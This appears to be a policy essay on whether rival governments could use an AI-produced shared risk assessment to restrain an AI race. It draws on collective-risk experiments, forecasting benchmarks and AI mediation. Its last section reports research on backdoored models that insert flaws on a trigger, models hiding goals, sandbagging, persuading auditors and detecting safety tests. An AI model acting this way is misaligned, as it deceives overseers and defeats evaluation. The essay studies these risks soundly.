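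If the line could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, the group does best by buying all 200, which leaves each player with €10. But a player who does not buy her ten expensive chips saves €10. She loses €0.50 in payments from the pot and adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing €15, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she can expect to finish with €18. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, because if all ten players reason this way, the pot holds only 100 chips, disaster is certain and everyone finishes with nothing.

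Let W be the width of the range in which the line might lie, X the loss from disaster, c the cost of an expensive chip and b the payment the buyer receives from it. Within the range, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W, which is worth X/W to the buyer. Buying is worthwhile if X/W + b is at least c, which means W can be at most X/(c − b). With these payoffs the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is wider, buyers are again tempted to let others pay.

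When the line is known, any loss above €5.25 makes a player want to buy her share if the others buy theirs, so it hardly matters whether the loss is €10 or €20. But when the line is uncertain, a bigger loss makes a wider range tolerable under the rule. Doubling X to €30 would raise the limit to about 31.6 chips.

### What the players did

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and ran ten groups of ten under each of four conditions. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute. A computerised spinning wheel, which everyone could watch, decided whatever was uncertain.

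When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided disaster. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance of escaping it. Results were about as bad when both were uncertain. After the wheel was spun, all 20 groups in the two conditions with an uncertain threshold ended in disaster.

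Players who faced an uncertain line made higher proposals on average than players who knew the line (166 chips against 152) and pledged slightly more, but they contributed about half of what they had pledged. In the two conditions with a known line, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had promised. Groups in those conditions aimed exactly at the line, so one player giving far less than pledged was enough to cause each of the two failures.

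The experiment does not rule out that the size of the harm matters, because every loss it used was well above the €5.25 that players needed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the cost of a catastrophe decides which game two states are in. But in the AI race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the point at which a player deploys its system does not depend on how costly the disaster would be, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. Nuclear deterrence works differently, since waiting keeps the peace and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If a government believes its rival will go ahead regardless, an assessment that raises the expected death toll may not change its decision.

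### Looking for the dividing line

The rule predicts a sudden change in behaviour at a width of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with another 300 students and three narrower ranges, all centred on 150.

| Where the line could lie | Average number of chips in the pot | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
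|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, groups went from a fair chance of safety to none, even though the range was still centred on 150 and the harm was the same. Pledges lost their value at about the same point. With narrower ranges, players used them mainly to tell others what they would do, but with wider ranges they used them to get others to contribute.

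The limit depends on how the loss compares with the cost of contributing, so a figure such as "within 3 percent" does not generalize to games with other payoffs.

### When nobody knows the odds

Players in those games knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but no one can say that about AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared thresholds with known and unknown odds. In the experiment, 180 students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

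For some groups the line was €120. For others it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the remaining groups, neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. Before the game, one student had gone to another room and spread 52 balls over the 13 values however they liked, without knowing why, and a draw from those balls later fixed the line.

All ten groups with a known line reached €120, compared with two of the ten with known odds and none of the ten with unknown odds. Average contributions were €121, €101 and €83 respectively. The drop from a known line to an uncertain one is well established, but with only ten groups in each condition, the further drop from known to unknown odds is less secure. That second drop is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for what groups proposed and what they paid in the first round.

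Groups that faced unknown odds all proposed sensible targets, but these proposals barely predicted what the groups would go on to do. Their first-round payments were a much better guide. The six members of the worst group paid €6 between them in the first round and €26 by the end, while the best group paid €14 and €118. Asked afterwards, 40 percent of the players with unknown odds said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew where the line was. When a danger is this unclear, an early and visible sacrifice may do more to secure cooperation than a joint declaration.

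### Warnings that arrive partway through

A real assessment would arrive in the middle of a race that had begun under much greater uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reproduced this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in a ten-round game much like the one just described. The line was either $120 or somewhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the groups facing the wide range received a surprise message that narrowed it by 70 percent, to $84–$156, or by 90 percent, to $108–$132.

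The 70 percent cut had no detectable effect. After the 90 percent cut, groups paid in significantly more during the second half than groups that received no warning, and ended with about as much as groups that had known the line from the start. Thirty percent of groups reached $120 without a warning, 70 percent did with the precise warning, and 90 percent did when they knew the line.

Those figures make the warning look better than it was, because $120 was only the middle of the range and the real threshold could be higher. With that possibility included, the chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42 to 61 percent. Neither increase is statistically significant with ten groups in each condition, so the safest conclusion is that a precise warning made people contribute more and probably made them safer.

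Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached the $132 total that would have guaranteed safety, though it would have cost each player only $2 more than the midpoint. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted roughly even odds of disaster. Rivals who receive a range may do the same, so an assessor that wants them to stay safe should probably state the lower edge of the danger zone as a separate figure.

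Uncertainty also did less harm in the repeated games than in the single-round games, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of success. Players who could watch one another for ten rounds kept up some cooperation even without a warning. The repeated version is probably the closer analogy, since developers also watch one another over years.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then tested a harder case, in which the warning is also bad news. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six conditions. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece. Some groups were first told that the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. This is like aiming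 to limit warming to 2°C and then learning that the limit is nearer 1.5°C.

| What the groups heard about the line | Groups that paid in at least 100 tokens | Groups that paid in at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 25 of 25 (100%) | Not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 20 of 25 (80%) | Not compared |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 100 to 200 | Nearly all | 7 of 25 (28%) |
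| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

(For the 24 groups in the fifth row, Hurlstone and colleagues give 90 percent, which is impossible with 25 groups. Their significance test fits 24.)

The warnings sharply raised contributions in the second half, and nearly every warned group passed the old target of 100. But the new target was 150, and only 36 percent of the groups given the more precise warning reached it. That is not reliably better than the 28 percent among groups that had faced a vague target of around 150 from the start.

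Part of the trouble was that groups had paid in only about 60 tokens by the time the warning came. The five players could add at most 100 more in the remaining rounds, so they needed to give almost everything they were allowed to. A precise threshold helps much less when meeting it is expensive. Even groups that knew from the beginning that the threshold was exactly 150 tokens, three-quarters of their money, failed more than a third of the time.

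### Whether AI danger has a line

All these games have a cliff, because everyone loses if the group is even one token short. It is not clear that AI development has one. Misuse probably grows gradually as models become more capable and more people use them. Loss of control looks more like a cliff, particularly if AI systems that do most of the research on their successors can suddenly speed up that research, but nobody has shown that it is one.

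Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer a model that may fit better. Two firms advance their technology while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms could advance. There is no danger below the threshold. Above it, the chance of disaster per unit of time grows with the distance from the threshold. The danger may jump at the threshold but does not have to. When the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either can happen. So restraint is possible without a sudden jump in danger, provided the danger rises steeply enough.

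The threshold in this model moves, so assessors have to keep revising their estimates of it. Technology already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Firms that are level with each other stop and wait if they are only a little above the threshold, but if they are far above it, the wait would be so long and risky that they do better to keep racing. A very late warning could therefore remove the reason to stop, a worse result than in the token game, where people still tried after a late warning.

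The firms in that model can see the threshold and each other's progress. When the threshold is uncertain, the rule from the chip game suggests how much vagueness rivals could tolerate. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere in the next 100 steps of capability, each equally likely, and the rival is not advancing. One more step carries a 1 percent chance of disaster. A government that thinks a disaster would be 50 times as bad as a step is good will take it. Each safe step makes the next one slightly riskier, and a government that weighs each step separately will continue until 50 steps remain, by which time it has run a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it thought a disaster would be 100 times as bad, it would never start.

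The losses at stake in AI could be so large that a much vaguer line than any that worked in Magdeburg would be enough. But that is true only for governments that already think the losses are enormous compared with the gains, and the rivals who most need persuading don't think so.

### What could stand in for the line

If the real danger threshold can't be found, rivals could agree on one of their own. They might agree to stop when a model first completes, unaided, a research task that takes a skilled engineer a month, or when AI systems do more than a fixed share of a developer's research. Such a threshold would be known to everyone, easy to state, and easy to check for anyone with access.

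At the 2009 climate talks, governments adopted 2°C as the scientific limit on warming, and a year later they were discussing 1.5°C. Their pledges were too weak to meet either limit. Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation is that a limit restrains people only if they believe crossing it will bring disaster. An agreed limit chosen from a wide range of possible ones would not restrain AI developers in this way, because going slightly past it would add only slightly to the danger. The parties would have to penalize violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out and so made joining worthwhile for each country as long as others joined.

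A stand-in would still be useful without a penalty, because it tells both sides what to look for and when to meet again. In the 2025 study and the later one by Hurlstone and colleagues, the groups' most recent promises best predicted what they eventually did. This is a reason for rivals to make new commitments after each test result rather than rely on earlier ones.

### How far apart the estimates are

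Expert estimates of AI risk are far less precise than the warnings that worked in the laboratory. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or higher. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent.

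Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. They also measured different things over different periods, which explains some of the spread. Even so, the highest of these figures is more than 60 times the lowest.

The bigger problem is that these estimates give the probability of a disaster but not the level of capability, or the share of automated research, at which it would begin. A government could accept 10 percent as the overall chance without knowing whether the next training run is the dangerous one. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei did discuss the timing of a threshold, but they differed by several years on when AI would surpass people at everything. An assessor that got rivals to agree only on the overall probability would leave open where the danger begins, which mattered more in these experiments.

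### What the games leave out

The stakes were small. Players in Australia earned about $20 each, and those online could earn at most £20 on top of their fee. Most of the others were German students. Ministers may be more careful than these players because a country is at stake, or less careful because the players risked their own money, while the consequences of a minister's decisions fall on others.

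In these games, a player who held back her chips kept some money, but she gained no power over the others and could win nothing by getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds competition to get ahead. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

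Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this result held in only some versions of the analysis. Because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, the game provides little evidence about how people would respond to a shared disaster. It does suggest that people in a race respond more to their rival's choices than to the size of the danger.

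The experimenters also supplied every warning, and no player had any reason to doubt them. A 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg, described in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), comes closest to an exception. Players could pay to learn privately exactly where the threshold was. Groups did better when they had this option, and better still when everyone could see who had used it. That fits the case for common knowledge, since a player who was seen buying the information can't later claim not to have known. But even these players knew that the information they bought was true. A Chinese official reading an estimate from an American AI system, or an American official reading one from a Chinese system, would first want to know how the system had arrived at it.

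## How AI systems would produce the assessment

A shared assessment written largely by AI is still a plan, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) came closest to running the whole procedure in *Scalable Delphi*, where language models did the work of a Delphi panel. The Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, is a way to estimate things nobody can measure directly. Experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of one another's arguments, and revise. Lorenz and Fritz applied their version mainly to cyberattacks, where they could check some of the answers. For a shared assessment, rival governments would also have to agree on the questions beforehand and accept the result.

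### Questions and evidence

The parties start with a worry, such as losing control of AI systems that do AI research, and have to turn it into questions whose answers nobody can dispute later. "Will AI research become dangerous by 2028?" is too vague. "Will any of these six developers report before 2028 that AI systems ran more than half of its experiments without human approval?" is better, provided the developers have agreed to report it. The parties cannot check an estimate of the overall chance of losing control, such as 10 percent, against what happens by a given date, so they have to break that chance into smaller quantities and agree on how to combine them.

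Since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, engineers have estimated the risk of catastrophic nuclear reactor failure by splitting it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why this method transfers badly to AI. It assumes that people can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Any route to disaster that nobody thinks of is left out of the total, making the estimate too low by an unknown amount.

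The assessor then gathers test results, incident reports, research papers and whatever confidential data the developers will share. Ideally, every model on the panel reads the same fixed collection of documents. Confidential data are harder to include because, as Forethought concedes, no system is yet secure enough to process a rival's secrets without leaking them.

Gaps in the evidence collected can make an AI system's estimates much less accurate. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked models to estimate it from other agents' rates. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software vulnerabilities, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was 0.92 when the models saw the agents' names and a description of the test, but −0.40 when they saw only numbers. Most of the improvement came from the names, so the models were probably relying on what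 they had learned about those agents in training. They would have no such knowledge of a rival's secret model.

### Estimates and how to combine them

In the system Lorenz and Fritz built, each panellist is a language model acting as a particular kind of expert. It gives a probability, a plausible range and written reasons. Another model summarises the arguments for higher and lower figures without attributing them, and the panellists revise their estimates. This produces revised estimates and a record of why each one changed.

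The panellists may be too alike because one model plays all five, so they are not independent experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated experts with human ones on the same ransomware scenario. The simulated experts differed less from one another than the human experts did, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. In some cases they also judged, implausibly, that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do only an easier task.

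A panel's figures may also contradict one another. Suppose a model puts the chance of a serious incident next year at 30 percent and the chance of no serious incident at 60 percent. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those odds, with each bet paying $100 if it won, would spend $90 and collect $100 whatever happened. Gamblers call this a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind that language models' forecasts allowed, using events based on stock returns. It found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold. The check doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so rivals could run it on forecasts of catastrophe, though forecasts that pass could still be wrong.

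To combine the estimates, the assessor takes the average, or the median if a few extreme figures would distort the average. The combined range needs more care than the central figure, because the panellists' ranges in Lorenz and Fritz's tests contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. In the laboratory games, people cooperated when the range was narrow, so an assessor that understates its uncertainty could secure restraint on false grounds and lose both governments' trust when they discovered the error.

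Adding more models doesn't always help. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between AI forecasters and human professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best AI forecasters combined were nearly level with the professionals, but all 274 combined did far worse. If every government could add its favourite model to the panel, the result might suffer in the same way. The parties would do better to choose models by their track records.

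### Disagreement, review and updating

When estimates differ, the next step is to find out why. Suppose an American model estimates a 40 percent chance of losing control of AI and a Chinese model estimates 8 percent. Both multiply the chance that developers hand most of their research to AI by the chance that present safety methods then fail. If the American calculation is 0.8 × 0.5 and the Chinese one is 0.8 × 0.1, the estimates differ only in the chance that the safety methods fail, so the governments know to fund experiments that test those methods.

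Sometimes the models have understood a question differently from human experts. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz's panel of models consistently answered one question differently from the experts. They read the models' reasons and found that the question was ambiguous about which conditions to take for granted. After they clarified it and ran the panel again, the estimates were consistent. With a human panel, they would have had to reconvene the experts.

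People then review the draft, along with its evidence and reasoning, and either sign it or send it back. Reviewers who trust the system too much will sign any draft, while those under instructions from their government or company will bargain over the risk estimate. One safeguard would be to let reviewers change an assumption and order a new run, but not edit the estimate.

The assessor would repeat the assessment on fixed dates. Lorenz and Fritz similarly updated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, adding observations that the original experts never saw. But developers will probably have released new versions of the AI models by the next date. If the estimate rises from 8 to 14 percent, the danger may have grown, or the new model may give higher figures. The parties can separate the two effects by also running the old model on the new evidence and the new model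 on the old evidence.

### Scoring the assessors

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares two assessors on five invented questions.

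| Event in the coming year | Happened? | Assessor A's forecast | A's score | Assessor B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model finishes a month-long engineering task unaided | Yes | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| A developer lets AI systems approve their own training runs | No | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Outside testers catch a model hiding its abilities | Yes | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
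| A model copies itself out of a developer's network | No | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A government orders a developer to stop a training run | No | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| Average | | | 0.084 | | 0.164 |

Assessor B was closer on four of the five questions but has about twice the error overall, because squaring adds a large penalty for a confident mistake. Squaring also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. This discourages exaggeration only on questions that eventually get an answer.

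Five questions are far too few to rank two assessors, and even a hundred may not be enough. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions, but the margin of error ran from almost 5 points behind to more than 2 ahead.

### How good AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually accurate forecasting records. It converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is a guess, and adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Before that adjustment, assessor A would score 71 and assessor B just under 60. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reported in October that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language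 models without special tuning score a little over 61.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had already announced in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

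The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same months. The professionals' lead over the ten best bots was 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August. On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people.

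Forecasting well requires finding and weighing evidence, so these results are also some evidence of how well AI can synthesise research. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for material, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines forecasts from several models. But a system can misread a paper and still give a good probability, and scientists on both sides would check how a shared assessment described each paper. Forethought rates language models highly at gathering and condensing information, but is less sure that they can already accurately map a live disagreement, which is closer to what rival governments would need.

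### Why a good record says little about disasters

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study of threats to humanity now have answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought the long-term risks were. Knowing who had forecast well so far therefore did not help to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

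One reason is that forecasters can score well on short-run questions by expecting little to change. A simple rule that assumed no change did better than the individual forecasters in the 2022 study, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That advice is sensible for predicting next quarter's car deliveries but could be badly wrong for an unprecedented disaster.

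The Brier score hardly helps either. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference that would soon disappear among their other forecasts. If the catastrophe happens, their scores will show who was closer, but too late to help prevent it.

AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. In the 2022 study, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasts were also too low over the past 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems,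 but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of such a solution that year, though he adds that some experts don't think AI is unusually hard to forecast.

An assessor with an excellent general record might therefore tell both governments that a danger was years away when it was months away. The heads of AI companies did best by Todd's reckoning and were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18. Rivals would have good reason to suspect those forecasts, since they come from people selling the technology. It seems fairer to score everyone's past forecasts of AI progress separately from their forecasts of elections or share prices, and to weight the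 panel by its members' records on AI.

### Indicators and conditional forecasts

One proposed remedy is to score the assessors on their forecasts of near-term indicators. The parties would list events likely to occur on the way to a disaster, such as models evading their monitors in tests. This would give useful evidence within months, but an assessor could predict every indicator correctly and still be wrong about whether those events lead to disaster.

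Conditional forecasts are closer to what governments need to know, which is how the danger would change if they slowed down. They also avoid penalizing warnings that work. If a forecast of disaster persuades both sides to stop and no disaster follows, ordinary scoring counts the forecast as a mistake. A forecast of what will happen "if development continues at its present pace" is not scored once the parties slow down.

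Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but in November they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that models also did worse on simpler exercises when they had to work with conditional probabilities.

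Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision has. Governments might slow AI development because an AI system had already caused a serious accident. Disasters could then be more likely in the years when governments slow down, even though slowing down reduced the risk. Alexander suggests having AI forecast many combinations of circumstances, so that analysts can compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would be far too many for a human panel to forecast.

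The Institute is testing such causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times. They can then compare the forecast with the decision's actual effects. Researchers cannot replay real government decisions this way, so success in *Freeciv* would be encouraging evidence about the method but not much evidence about AI danger.

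### Writing a statement both sides accept

The assessment also needs a text that opposed governments can endorse. The best-known attempt to produce such texts with AI is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts 16 group statements, another model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this until it has four statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

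Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements represented majority and minority views in fair proportion, but that the revised ones gave the minority too much weight. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as a limit of the approach, because participants still have to read and reply, and proposes AI representatives to deliberate on their behalf. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation.

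The participants were members of the public discussing politics, whereas diplomats follow instructions and may gain from misleading the mediator. A voting rule also does little when two voters rank the drafts in opposite orders. In addition, the easiest statement to agree on is often vague. A system built to maximise agreement might offer "the risk is significant and deserves attention", which both governments could sign but neither would act on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism from the scholar Volpe, that aiming for consensus may conflict with genuine deliberation. For a shared assessment, the figures should probably come from the agreed calculation, and the mediator should draft only the words around them.

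### AI panels or human panels

The clearest advantage of AI is speed. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that modeling a single AI risk can take scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work. By the time a human panel finished, the AI systems it was assessing could be a generation old. Slow reporting cycles have also caused problems for the climate panel.

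AI panels are also easier to question than human experts, who would tire of repeated tests. Either government could change an assumption, remove a document, or ask the question in Chinese and then in English, and see how much the answer differed. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did as well as the American GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, so each government could run its own panel on the same evidence using models from its own country.

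The case for people rests partly on their judgement. Experts can notice that a question omits something important, although they have also misjudged AI progress, as the 2024 survey shows. Accountability may matter more, because a named scientist can explain a mistake to a parliament and lose her position over it. If a government halts a costly project because of an AI estimate that turns out to be wrong, somebody still has to answer for it, and officials may refuse to act on a figure they can't defend in their own words.

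Harford argues that forecasts are often valuable because people made them together. A reader with experience in scenario planning likewise warned, in reply to Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, that officials who receive ready-made scenarios may lose the habit of thinking about the future and consider fewer options. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Joint work would also help create common knowledge, because each delegation would see the other take the evidence seriously.

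But working together doesn't always bring people closer, as the months of argument in the 2022 study showed. The joint work might achieve more if officials focused on the points where the models disagree. They could choose the questions, write down their own estimates before seeing the AI panel's, and meet to discuss the assumptions behind the largest gaps. Each update would take perhaps a week of their time, most of it together.

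## How rivals could check an assessor they do not fully trust

If an AI panel warned Washington and Beijing about a training run, each government would want to know who had built the panel's models and what the builders stood to gain from the warning. Good forecasting scores would not rule out bias, since a model can forecast elections well and still be biased on a question that matters to its maker.

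### Grounds for doubt

Political slant is the easiest problem to measure. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four language models to score two technocratic policies from 0 to 100, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The versions of each policy differed only in which government backed it. GPT-5 averaged 80.5 with American backing and 66.6 with Chinese backing, and Gemini averaged 85.0 and 49.9. DeepSeek's averages were almost the same, at 85.2 and 84.8, but they fell to 74.8 and 61.5 when the prompt also requested a short justification. Each model scored each version of a policy only ten times, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the change in DeepSeek's scores is a problem for using models as risk assessors, because an assessment has to give reasons.

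An assessor's slant can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went along with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in the two languages. Two delegations querying the same assessor in their own languages could get different answers without knowing it.

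Official tests of a rival's models are political. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this finding from an American agency. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

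Much of the slant may enter during post-training, the late stage in which developers turn a base model, already trained on a huge body of text, into an assistant. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after this stage by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven shifted towards their maker's side. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. The Qwen result is more convincing than the overall count, because a split as lopsided as six to one would happen by chance one time in eight. All seven models are also far weaker than any likely assessor.

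A rival can look for slant in an assessor's ordinary answers, but a hidden behaviour appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An assessor could likewise give honest risk estimates in every test but understate the risk whenever the documents mentioned a particular data centre.

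In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find the goal. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but did not have its weights or training data, failed. A government would have the same limited access if a rival offered it an assessor as an online service.

Officials will also want the assessor to explain itself, but AI systems are very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems, laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters tried to change people's minds about British policy questions. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The AI systems made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. The total number of claims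 was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell which claims were false.

Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that helps little if a government has to decide within weeks. Officials with expert staff should be harder to mislead than paid survey participants, though Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with aims of its own could sway the people who audit it.

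Testing the assessor beforehand is getting harder too. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found the same ability in Chinese models, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by MEXC. On the laboratory's measure of test awareness, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, which implies that better assessors will be harder to test.

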